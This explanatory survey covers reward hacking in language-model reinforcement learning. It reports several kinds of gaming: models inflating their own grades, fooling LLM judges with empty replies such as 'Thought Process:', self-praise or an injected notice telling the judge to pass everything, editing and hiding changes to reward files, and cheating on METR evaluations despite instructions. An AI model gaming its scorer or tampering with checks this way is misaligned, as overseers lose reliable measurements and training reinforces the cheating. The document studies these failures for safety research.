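Zhao and colleagues saw biases toward both short and long responses in training. When they rewarded the logarithm of the sequence probability, Qwen2.5-3B's responses quickly became shorter and less accurate. Dividing the reward by length reversed the bias, and Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to write overly long responses. With the token-entropy reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B began repeating a single character after only a few updates, whatever the prompt. Models can fall into such loops without such training, but here repetition raised the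 reward, so training reinforced it.

### Five rewards on one model

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared all five rewards on one model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They trained it on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, and tuned the settings separately for each reward. Sequence probability made the answers too short, while token entropy and average log-probability led to repetition. Accuracy held up best under self-certainty and majority voting, where it declined gradually and did not collapse during the first pass through the data.

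At first, training with the majority-vote reward matched or beat training with ground truth on three sets of contest problems. Later, the vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of responses per question, and performance eventually degraded under nearly all settings. When they combined the most stable choices and trained for longer, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

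To test whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes, they also trained the model on 25 problems from MATH500, one at a time, for 100 epochs each, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. In the other three, the preferred answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. The outcome in those three seemed to depend on whether the response with the highest reward was usually correct.

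Training also changed the model's answers to problems it wasn't trained on. When He and colleagues trained the model on six problems whose highest-reward responses were mostly wrong, it still learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. A method can therefore improve a model's test scores while making it more certain of its mistakes on the training problems.

### How a majority vote feeds on itself

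The majority-vote reward is simple enough to calculate what training does to it. Under the usual objective, with a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to

reference probability × e^(reward/β)

A vote gives reward 1 to every response with the leading answer and 0 to the rest. If p is the total probability of the leading answer, one full round of optimisation changes it to

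p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to about 64%, then 83%, then 93%, because each round multiplies its odds by e. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. If the 40% answer is wrong and the correct one starts at 35%, the correct answer falls to about 21% after one round and 10% after two.

This calculation uses each round's policy as the reference for the next. With a fixed reference and β = 1, the leading answer would stop at 64%. But developers typically set β far lower. At β = 0.001, for example, the multiplier is e¹⁰⁰⁰, so by this formula even a fixed reference would hardly limit how far the policy could shift.

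He and colleagues prove that the leading answer's probability converges to 1 as long as it keeps its lead and each update makes some progress. To check this, they trained on four problems separately, with 1,024 responses per step. The leading answers began with shares of 7% to 15%, never lost their lead, and had shares of at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

Collecting more votes doesn't help when the model is usually wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound for questions with two possible answers. If the model gives the right answer with probability ρ below ½, the chance that m votes fail to produce a majority for the wrong one is at most

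exp(−2m(½ − ρ)²)

For ρ = 0.4, this is about 28% with 64 votes and 0.6% with 256, so the extra votes make the wrong label more certain. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Majority Voting* (2026) names this kind of failure in its title. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle and uses outside tools to correct popular wrong answers.

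The calculation also shows why accuracy can rise without any new knowledge. Suppose that on 60 of 100 questions, a model's most likely answer is right and has a probability of 60%. On the other 40, its most likely answer is wrong and the right one has a probability of 20%. A single sampled response is then correct 44% of the time on average. If training moves all the probability to the most likely answer to each question, accuracy rises to 60%.

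However, this predicts a plateau at 60%, not a collapse. The formula treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so what it learns on one question can affect its answers to the others.

### One answer for every question

If a model gives the same final answer to every question, every vote is unanimous, so every response earns the maximum reward. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that answers "0" to all mathematics problems.

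In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for answers that matched the majority vote among 32 of its own responses to each question. When trained on MATH or on past problems from the AIME contest, the model reached roughly the same peak accuracy on other contests as it did when trained with ground-truth answers. On the larger and harder DAPO set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of what ground-truth training eventually achieved, and then fell sharply. As accuracy fell, the vote reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The collapsed model wrote essentially random tokens, followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question.

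Both rewards come entirely from the model, but the random tokens differ from the padding because the two rewards score different parts of the text. A confidence reward scores every token, so the model drifts towards filling its context with text that is easy to predict. A vote counts only the final answer, so it doesn't reward the text before that answer for being predictable or even coherent.

Zhang and colleagues tried to make the vote harder to exploit by also rewarding the reasoning that leads to the answer. They measured how likely the model finds each candidate answer at intermediate points in its reasoning. A response scores well if its final answer is already the most likely candidate at most of those points and if the model settles on that answer early. Correct responses tended to have this pattern, and training on it gave results close to those from training on ground-truth answers.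 But the measurements still come from the model being trained, so a model that has settled on "0" from the first line could presumably score well too.

### Does an updating scorer prevent the hack?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer along with the policy prevents reward hacking. In their comparison, the policy learned to pad its output when the scorer was frozen but not when it was updated. He and colleagues also used updating scorers, but found that the choice of reward and settings affected when training collapsed and almost never whether it did. The later evidence favours He and colleagues.

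The length of training explains part of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues processed 128 problems per update, so one pass through their 7,500 problems took about 59 updates. In a longer test of two passes, or 15,000 problems, self-certainty remained near its peak while token entropy declined. The most stable setting in the study by He and colleagues collapsed after four passes through about 17,000 problems, or some 68,000 in total. They too saw no collapse from self-certainty during the first pass.

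Zhao and colleagues' appendix gives a further reason for doubt, because an updating scorer was evidently not enough to prevent padding in their 7-billion-parameter model. When they first applied their method to larger models, this one solved the given problem and then went straight on to an unrelated one. It did this before any training, and training made the behaviour more pronounced. They stabilised the run with a simpler system prompt, a lower learning rate and 16 responses per problem instead of seven.

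Other groups have since trained on self-certainty and seen it fail:

- Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, trained three models on MATH with Intuitor's reward. All three improved early and then deteriorated. In Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty rose while validation accuracy fell to zero.
- Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems. Prolonged training on self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.
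- In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, self-certainty climbed steeply while performance on programming problems got worse. Sampling more responses didn't help, and a KL penalty with β = 0.005 slowed the decline without stopping it.

Zhao and colleagues had reported that the same Llama model improved from 43.6% to 47.6% on MATH. The two results are consistent if Zhao and colleagues stopped training during the rise that Lu and colleagues also saw, though differences in training settings may have contributed to the difference in results.

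An updating scorer could still delay padding. It lets the policy raise its score by becoming more confident in the text it already writes, whereas with a frozen scorer the policy has to write different text. That added confidence leaves less to gain from padding. If the entropy of the reasoning in the earlier example falls from 0.6 to 0.1 nats, adding the solved problem lowers the average by 0.064 instead of 0.464. But GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, so even a small difference in reward can produce a large update. This explanation is a guess, and no experiment has tested it directly.

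Confusingly, Shafayat and colleagues found that freezing the labels made training *more* stable. They collected majority votes from the original model once and used the winning answers as fixed labels for training. The policy did about as well as it did when the votes were updated during training, and it did not collapse.

The two results are compatible because the researchers froze different things. Zhao and colleagues froze a scorer that rated any text the policy gave it, so the policy could search for text that the scorer overrated. Shafayat and colleagues froze a list of answers. With a fixed list, adding a solved problem to a response doesn't raise the reward, and answering "0" to everything earns a reward only on questions where the stored answer happens to be 0. But the list keeps all of the original model's mistakes.

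The result also depends on which tokens count towards the score. Lu and colleagues ranked the tokens of each response by certainty and rewarded only one part of the ranking at a time. Rewarding the most certain tenth gave fast early gains followed by a large decline. When they rewarded the least certain tenth, the model kept more of its early improvement and ended at about 60% validation accuracy. Padding a response with easy tokens should be less effective in this case, because those tokens don't enter the least certain tenth until they outnumber the reasoning tokens nine to one.

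The proposed method, SIF, compares responses at several levels of certainty. To beat another response, a response must be more certain at enough of those levels, and it earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the others it is compared with. After training on MATH with SIF, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 45.3% on 12 benchmarks, slightly below the 46.6% at its best checkpoint. The best checkpoint with Intuitor's reward averaged 43.5%.

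### Which models can learn this way?

Majority voting helped only some of the models that Rahman and colleagues trained. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had seen a lot of extra mathematics in pretraining, improved on both mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps, as it converged on a single output. The other models failed entirely.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model learned before reinforcement learning, and they tested this on Llama-3.2-3B. They fine-tuned the base model on 43,500 mathematics problems, with either the full reasoning or only the final solution. Majority voting then led to substantial gains only in models that had seen the reasoning. The gains were larger if the model had also been further pretrained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Majority voting does little more than reinforce a model's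 most common answer, which is more likely to be right if the model can already reason about the subject.

Results from He and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning on worked reasoning helps. By step 200, the majority-vote rewards for Qwen2.5-1.5B almost never matched ground truth. For a related model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, agreement stayed above 80% throughout.

### Small sets of questions

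These rewards remain useful when the set of problems is small. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a majority-vote reward on random subsets of DAPO-17k, for 600 steps each. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the model consistently learned to hack the reward. They repeated the three smallest sizes with different random seeds and found the same pattern.

One reason may be that a vote on a small set soon stops providing a training signal. Once all the responses to a question agree, they receive the same reward, so none scores above the average and the update is zero. On a large set, the model keeps encountering questions on which its answers differ, and a universal answer is one way to make them agree. He and colleagues also report that small sets change the model less. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057,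 about half the value with 512 problems.

This suits test-time training, in which developers train a model on the questions it has to answer, without the answers. Shafayat and colleagues did this with the 30 problems of AIME 2024. By the end, the model's responses to nearly every problem all gave the same answer, as they had after it collapsed, but this time the answer differed from problem to problem and accuracy stayed high. The trained model had only a limited advantage over a majority vote of the original model's responses, which is what one would expect if training mostly reinforces the answers the model already gave most often.

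*CoRE* (Mehrish, 2026) reports that test-time training by majority vote improved results by an average of 20.4 percentage points over a single response from the untrained model, across seven models and five benchmarks. The improvement was 21.7 points with a refined reward that also depended on how similar the responses' reasoning was and how confident the model was in them.

A further experiment by He and colleagues makes such gains harder to explain. They trained the model on 32 problems for which its original majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, every label produced by the vote was wrong, yet the model's accuracy on two other contests still improved. Since correct labels can't explain the improvement, perhaps training made the model better at finishing its answers in the right format, or more consistent on problems where its most common answer was already right.

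For larger sets, Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping early. Accuracy peaked at about the same step on all their test sets, and they could find the peak with correct answers to just 1% of the training problems. Training on only the easiest third of DAPO also postponed the collapse, and accuracy had still not dropped after three passes. They judged how easy a problem was by how much the model's responses agreed, so they needed no correct answers to choose the problems.

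He and colleagues found that the collapse can help developers choose a base model. They trained seven models by majority vote, with settings chosen to make them fail quickly, and recorded when agreement between the vote's rewards and ground truth fell below 1%. This took between 14 and 195 steps, depending on the model. The models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than running that training in full on all seven. A developer would still need some correct answers to compare with the rewards and detect the collapse, although He and colleagues describe the test as needing no ground truth.

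## What happens when a language model does the grading?

Confidence and majority-vote rewards infer a grade from a model's probabilities or answers. Developers can also ask a language model for the grade directly, using either the policy itself or a separate judge model. A self-grading model learns to give itself nearly full marks if training reinforces the grade as well as the answer. If training reinforces only the answer, the policy has to write something that earns a good grade. This can work well for a while, but policies have also learned to earn good grades with convincing wrong answers, praise for their own work and, in one case, little more than the words "Thought Process:".

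### Why full marks are optimal

Africa and Ting consider an agent whose reward depends only on what it observes. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its value, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Their lemma makes three assumptions:

- One action, the wireheading action, gives an expected observed reward of 1 in every state.
- Every task-focused action gives an expected observed reward of at most r, where r is less than 1.
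- The wireheading action is always available.

It follows that wireheading beats every task-focused action in every state. An agent that always wireheads collects

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

and no policy can do better, because 1 is the largest possible reward. An agent that begins with a task-focused action gets at most r for it and, at best, the maximum from then on:

r + γ/(1 − γ)

The first total exceeds the second by 1 − r, which is positive. For example, with γ = 0.9 and r = 0.8, the totals are 10 and 9.8.

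When a model grades itself, each action consists of an answer and a grade, and the grade is the reward. The model always gets a reward of 1 if it gives itself full marks, but averages less than 1 if it grades honestly, unless it never makes mistakes. The lemma therefore predicts that the model will inflate its grades. It doesn't predict whether the model will keep doing the task, because good and bad answers earn the same reward when both get full marks.

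The lemma also identifies the optimal behaviour, but training may not find it. REINFORCE can reinforce full marks only if the model sometimes awards them. A self-grader can easily do this, but other kinds of wireheading are much harder to discover by chance. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, never falsified its checklist in 10,000 separate attempts.

### Five hundred rounds of self-grading

Africa and Ting tested the prediction on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, or summarised news articles in one sentence. For the summaries, "accuracy" meant ROUGE, a measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples under one of three conditions.

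| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Outside grade |
| Honest | Yes | Outside grade |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so the comparison between them isolates the effect of letting the grade control the reward.

On summarisation, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. The average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and about 0.55 in the Honest condition, so control over the reward added roughly 0.37 to the gap.

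Some of that 0.37 probably comes from worse summaries rather than higher grades. If accuracy in the Honest condition was close to the Control figure of 0.20, the drop to 0.05 accounts for about 0.15 of the 0.37. The 0.55 also overstates the model's overconfidence, since even a good summary shares only some of its words with the reference. This affects both conditions, so it matters less when comparing them.

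In the Selfgrade condition, inflation was only about 0.20 on the film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that wireheading is more attractive on ambiguous tasks, where honest work earns less. A simpler reason may be that inflation can't exceed 1 minus accuracy. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can inflate its grades by at most 0.20, even if it gives itself full marks every time.

Llama mostly abandoned the task when it controlled its own reward, but Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. This fits the lemma, which implies no incentive to answer badly. Mistral may have kept an ability it already had.

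The experiment was small, with two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and simple tasks, and the manipulation was about as easy as it could be. The result is good evidence that training leads to wireheading when the model only has to output a high number, but we can infer little from it about manipulations that take several steps.

### When training reinforces only the answer

Self-grading can work much better than this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) asked a model "Is the answer correct?" after each of its answers and used the log-probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. Qwen3-4B-Base began at about 30% accuracy on the GSM8K word problems and soon passed 90%, closely matching a model trained with the answer key. Some of the gain may have come from learning the required answer format.

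This result probably differs from Africa and Ting's because the two training programs updated different things. Africa and Ting's program adjusted the probabilities of both the answer and the grade, so the model could learn directly to award full marks. Rentschler and Roberts adjusted only the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Their model might still have become more lenient, because it used the same parameters to answer and to judge, but the results were similar when a frozen copy of the original model did the judging.

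With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model's reasoning became formulaic, with phrases like "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and it repeated its final answer many times. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the fall in accuracy.

Showing the judge the correct answer on 1% of the training problems did largely prevent it. The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few were enough. Raising the probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only about 0.1 to the reward. If a judge that knows the right answer gives "Yes" a probability of 0.0001, the reward is −9.2, so a rare check can outweigh many small gains from persuasive wording.

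Another approach is to reward a model for grading its own work accurately. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that the model tended to grade its own proofs as correct even when a separate verifier disagreed. Its developers trained it to write a proof and then grade it, with more reward when its grade matched the verifier's. The model then loses reward if it gives a flawed proof full marks, provided the verifier detects the flaw.

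### More convincing wrong answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far a judge's verdicts can diverge from the correct answers. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K training problems, then accepted or rejected each answer without seeing the answer key. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then made the accepted answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. After two rounds of training, Zhou compared the judge's verdicts on 1,319 test problems with the answer key. Zhou calls the key a hidden anchor because neither the model being trained nor the judge sees it.

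The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The pass rate has two parts:

accuracy × P(accept | right) + (1 − accuracy) × P(accept | wrong)

Before training, about 21% of the model's answers were right. The judge accepted about 96% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones, or about 72% of all answers (0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 ≈ 0.72), so most of the answers it accepted were wrong. Training barely changed how many wrong answers the model wrote, but it made the judge accept more of them.

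Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by telling the model to return a short structured answer and disabling its usual reasoning. This left many wrong answers that training could make convincing. The gap between the pass rate and accuracy can't exceed 1 minus accuracy, the same ceiling as for self-grades. When the models could reason first, they got 76–88% right before training, and the gap after training was only about 0.09 to 0.13. The headline figures therefore come from a model working well below its ability, though they may also be relevant to problems that are hard for a model even with reasoning.

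Zhou showed that the pass rate rose mainly because the answers changed, not because the judge, which was the same model as the policy, became more lenient. The test was to have the original model judge answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 problems, it accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones. When Zhou repeated the training with the answer key as the reward, the pass rate did not rise in this way and accuracy improved slightly.

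Other judges also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. These figures are from the run with the panel's lowest acceptance rate.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

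Using the strict panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. A Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel also accepted more wrong answers.

Zhou argues that a judge looking at a proposed answer scores its plausibility, not its correctness. Different judges tend to find the same mistakes plausible, so adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. The best evidence comes from changing the judge's instructions. The judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, even though the proposed answer was visible throughout.

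The judge solved about 93% of the problems when it worked without seeing the proposed answer. A judge working independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so it should accept at most about 7% of wrong answers. It accepted 72%, so the proposed answer must have influenced its working. When Zhou rewarded the policy for matching an independent solution, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs.

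Having a judge write its own solution first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. In a test without training, Zhou also had judges choose among 16 candidate programs for each coding task. When a judge with 8 billion parameters wrote its own solution first, the gap between its verdicts and the unit tests fell from 0.38 to 0.23. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64.

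When Gemma-3-12B was both policy and judge, the pass rate rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs. The other two runs differed only in their random seeds and showed no such inflation.

### Answers with no content

A judge with an answer key can fail even more badly than Zhou's judges, which had none. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge saw the question, the response and the correct answer, and only had to decide whether the response matched the answer.

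During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On another 5,000 questions, 94% of its outputs were just "Thought Process:", and most of the rest were openings like "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these outputs correct.

The researchers then gave ten empty responses, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution", to several judges. Averaged over five collections of questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 67% of them, GPT-4o 15%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and o1 6%. Some individual rates were much higher than these averages. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space as the answer to 58% of the competition problems in MATH.

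Larger judges weren't reliably better, since Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 13%. Zhao, Liu and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare their own solution, rather than the response, with the answer key. In line with this, removing the question from the judge's prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's errors on GSM8K from 88% to zero. On more general questions, errors fell from 51% to 5% in one collection but only from 62% to 50% in another.

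Solving the problem first prevented errors in Zhou's experiment because the judge had to compare its solution with the proposed answer. Here it can cause errors, because a judge that compares its solution with the answer key learns only that it has solved the problem correctly.

All of these judges are from 2025 or earlier. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested two newer ones on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each empty response on at most 1.5% of the problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "Thought process:" on 3% but a lone opening brace, "{", on 85%. A policy may need only one such flaw to exploit a judge.

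### Which flaw does training find?

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers does not reliably predict whether a policy will learn to exploit it in training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a judge with 1.5 billion parameters to recognise correct mathematical answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Fine-tuning raised the average share it recognised from 49% to 62%, and its acceptances were also more often right. However, a policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge but not the original.

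Lyu and colleagues offer an explanation. Training can reinforce a bad response only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. In their experiments, the policy wrote 256 responses per step, so an exploit earns on average

256 × P(policy writes it) × P(judge accepts it)

rewards per step. They call this product the exploit's exposure. An exploit that makes up 4% of responses and succeeds half the time earns about five rewards per step. One that makes up 0.3% of responses and always succeeds earns fewer than one, although it would be the better strategy for a policy that already knew both.

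They tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to produce 14 kinds of empty response at different rates, then training it against seven judges. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first exploit to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only six. Exposure also explains Huang and colleagues' result. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

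The wireheading lemma leaves out that the first exploit training finds may not be the optimal one, because the first depends on what the policy already tends to do. In some runs, the policy later switched to an exploit that the judge accepted more often, so training can keep moving towards the optimum as long as the policy still samples the better exploit.

Difficulty matters too. Policies exploited the judges only on hard problems, and the GRPO formula suggests why. In a group of eight responses, if the judge accepts a fraction q, each accepted response has an advantage of

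√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

This is about 1.9 when q is 0.2 and 0.7 when q is 0.64, so training reinforces an exploit much more strongly when few honest answers succeed.

The researchers had to plant the exploits because the small policy almost never produced them on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy contained one, and the runs without planted exploits showed no hacking within 300 steps. The collapse to "Thought Process:" suggests that larger policies may behave differently.

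Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added a flaw to the judge. They trained Qwen3-4B on a normal judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 when the response had a particular feature. On instruction-following tasks, the model began to exploit a bonus for using certain words around step 116 and a bonus for praising its own answer around step 478, but it never exploited a bonus for blessing the reader.

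They attribute the timing to how often the feature accompanies good answers early in training. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so ordinary training discouraged it at first. This explanation is plausible but rests on six cases. The damage was clearer, as the score on a separate instruction-following test fell from 31.7 before training to 23.7 for the policy that learned to praise itself, but rose to 33.3 after training without the bonus.

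Self-praise also arises without a planted bonus. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), developers trained a model to predict what a software environment would return after an agent's action. The model learned to insert remarks such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions and to repeat key terms from the judge's prompt.

### Stronger judges and incomplete rubrics

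Using a stronger judge often helps. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a policy trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge wrote implausibly long replies, repeated earlier turns and offered several alternative replies in parentheses. These tricks all worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. However, the researchers did not train a policy against Opus 4.5, and such a policy might have learned other tricks.

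In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions against both a weak and a strong judge. The judge checked each answer against a rubric, or list of criteria. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured how many of the judge's newly given credits a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

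With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rejected share on medical questions grew from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Most of the mistakes were mundane. In a third of them, the criterion required two things and the judge gave credit for one. Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes, but GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, made about seven times as many.

Even with the strong judge, the trained policy's answers became less concise and less factually accurate, though they covered more of the rubric's points. Judges using the rubric preferred these answers, while judges comparing overall quality preferred the original model's. A judge that applied the rubric perfectly would still reward the trained policy's answers, because the problem is what the rubric omits.

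### Which of these cases are wireheading?

Under Africa and Ting's formal definition, a task-focused action affects the observed reward only by changing the state of the world, and an action that affects it in any other way is wireheading. Their self-grading models clearly meet this definition, because the model sets its own grade regardless of what it has written. Making the model a better judge would not help, since training would still reward it for reporting full marks.

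With a separate judge, whether an answer counts as wireheading depends on how we define the state. If the state is the text of the answer, nothing a policy writes in its answer can be wireheading, even an instruction to the judge. If the state is only whether the answer is correct, needless length counts as wireheading whenever it raises the score. Neither definition is very useful, so it is better to ask why the judge gave the wrong grade.

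In Zhou's experiment, the judge accepted wrong answers as correct but rejected almost all of them once it had worked through the problems itself. These are ordinary grading errors that training made more frequent, even though the policy and the judge were the same model. Giving credit for half-met rubric criteria is also a grading error, while omissions from the rubric are flaws in the specification.

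The grading error triggered by "Thought Process:" is stranger. The phrase contains no instructions to the judge and no claim about the answer, so the policy seems to have found a fault in the judge without taking control of it. This might still count as wireheading under Armstrong's broader test, because the verdict no longer measures correctness.

Text addressed to the judge is different because it can change how the judge evaluates the answer. One of the exploits that Lyu and colleagues planted is written to look like a system notice requiring every check to return a positive verdict. If the judge obeys it, the policy is wireheading. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish tampering with a reward function from tampering with its input, but a judge model reads its instructions and the answer in the same context window, so one piece of text can do both.

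Self-praise falls somewhere between these cases. A judge may treat a false claim such as "all fields correctly populated" as evidence about the answer, or the wording may raise the score whether or not the judge accepts the claim. One could test this by giving the judge proof that the claim is false and checking whether the praise still raises the score.

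## Have models tampered with the code that scores them?

Models have altered files that compute or record a score, but the documented cases come mainly from experiments that made this easy. Developers and evaluators have since reported much more of other kinds of cheating, where the model finds the answers or satisfies a weak test but leaves the scorer unchanged. There is very little public evidence that a model has altered the signal that updates its weights.

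When a model exploits a weak test or steals an answer key, the scorer works as written but accepts work it shouldn't. When a model alters the scorer during an evaluation, developers get a false measurement, but the model doesn't change because nobody trains it on the result. When a model alters its training signal, the next update can make it more likely to tamper again.

### From flattery to the reward file

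Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an early test of whether minor cheating can lead to tampering. A team led by Carson Denison trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. At first, the model earned reward by agreeing with the user's political views. In a later task, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look complete, as models did in McKee-Reid and colleagues' experiment on reflection.

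In the last task, the researchers gave the model access to a file that supposedly computed its reward, and to a second file that tested whether anyone had changed the first. The user asked only how many rounds of training the model had completed. The researchers never trained the model on this task, so any tendency to tamper had to carry over from the earlier ones.

The model edited the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (0.14%) and hid the edit in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful made no attempt in 100,000 trials, so its true rate is probably below 0.003%. Training on the earlier tasks almost certainly caused the difference.

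When Anthropic trained away the flattery, the model tampered much less often, but still significantly more often than the one that had skipped the earlier tasks. Ordinary harmlessness training made no significant difference. The conditions favoured tampering throughout, because the researchers told the model that it was in training and gave it a hidden scratchpad for its plans.

In the final test, the model altered a scoring file during an evaluation, but that file played no part in its training. The checklist task comes closer to tampering with a training signal, because training rewarded the model for falsifying a record. However, the researchers had set up the training to reward this.

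### Did the model want the reward?

The reward file returned −10 for every input. One reader of the published transcripts argued that in most of the flagged samples, the model noticed this, assumed it was a bug and tried to fix it. The model often explained that a constant reward would prevent learning, and often told the user what it had changed. No working training program would contain such a file, and nothing in the folder answered the user's question. The reader concluded that the model was mostly doing its best with a confusing task. In one sample, the model raised the reward to 15, wrote a long run of celebratory nonsense words, and then decided to return to the original task.

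A second reader, who was collaborating with the team on another project, labelled 25 of the samples. The model seemed to have a bad motive in 14 of them. In six, its behavior was fairly clearly malign and it also hid the edit from the user. If the same proportions hold for all 45 edits, the rate falls from 0.14% to about 0.08% on the looser standard and 0.03% on the stricter one. Even 0.03% is about ten times the highest plausible rate for the model trained only to be helpful.

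The researchers replied that editing the reward file was objectionable whatever the reason, because the user had asked only for a count. They had claimed only that such tampering could arise, so halving a very small number would not change their conclusion. They agreed that the setting was unrealistic and that they had cut too much discussion of the model's reasoning. They then added a passage to the paper saying that some of this reasoning looked malicious, some benign and some confused.

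The comparison between the two models seems the best answer to the first reader. If the model edited the file only because it looked broken, the helpful model should sometimes have tried to repair it too, but it never did. However, the experiment can't show whether the earlier tasks taught the model to value reward or only to edit any file that prevented a good result.

Another commenter pointed out that even rare tampering would matter in real training, because training would reinforce it. If the file had been the real scorer and the policy had written 256 responses per step, as in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, seven successes in 32,768 trials would mean a concealed edit about once every 18 steps.

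### Cheating in later evaluations

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that recent frontier models were reward hacking on its tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's figures for five versions of the instructions.

| Addition to the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
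| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

All the percentages are multiples of five, so each may come from as few as 20 attempts, and a ten-point difference could be just two attempts. Still, no instruction came close to stopping the behaviour.

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small independent replication of one METR result. The task was to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. OpenAI's o3 cheated in all ten runs, according to a language model that judged them. Explicit instructions to train the model and not to copy a reference model made no difference. When the prompt warned that cheating would lead to disqualification, o3 cheated in three of ten runs. A drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but with ten runs the true rate after the warning could be from about 7%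 to 65%.

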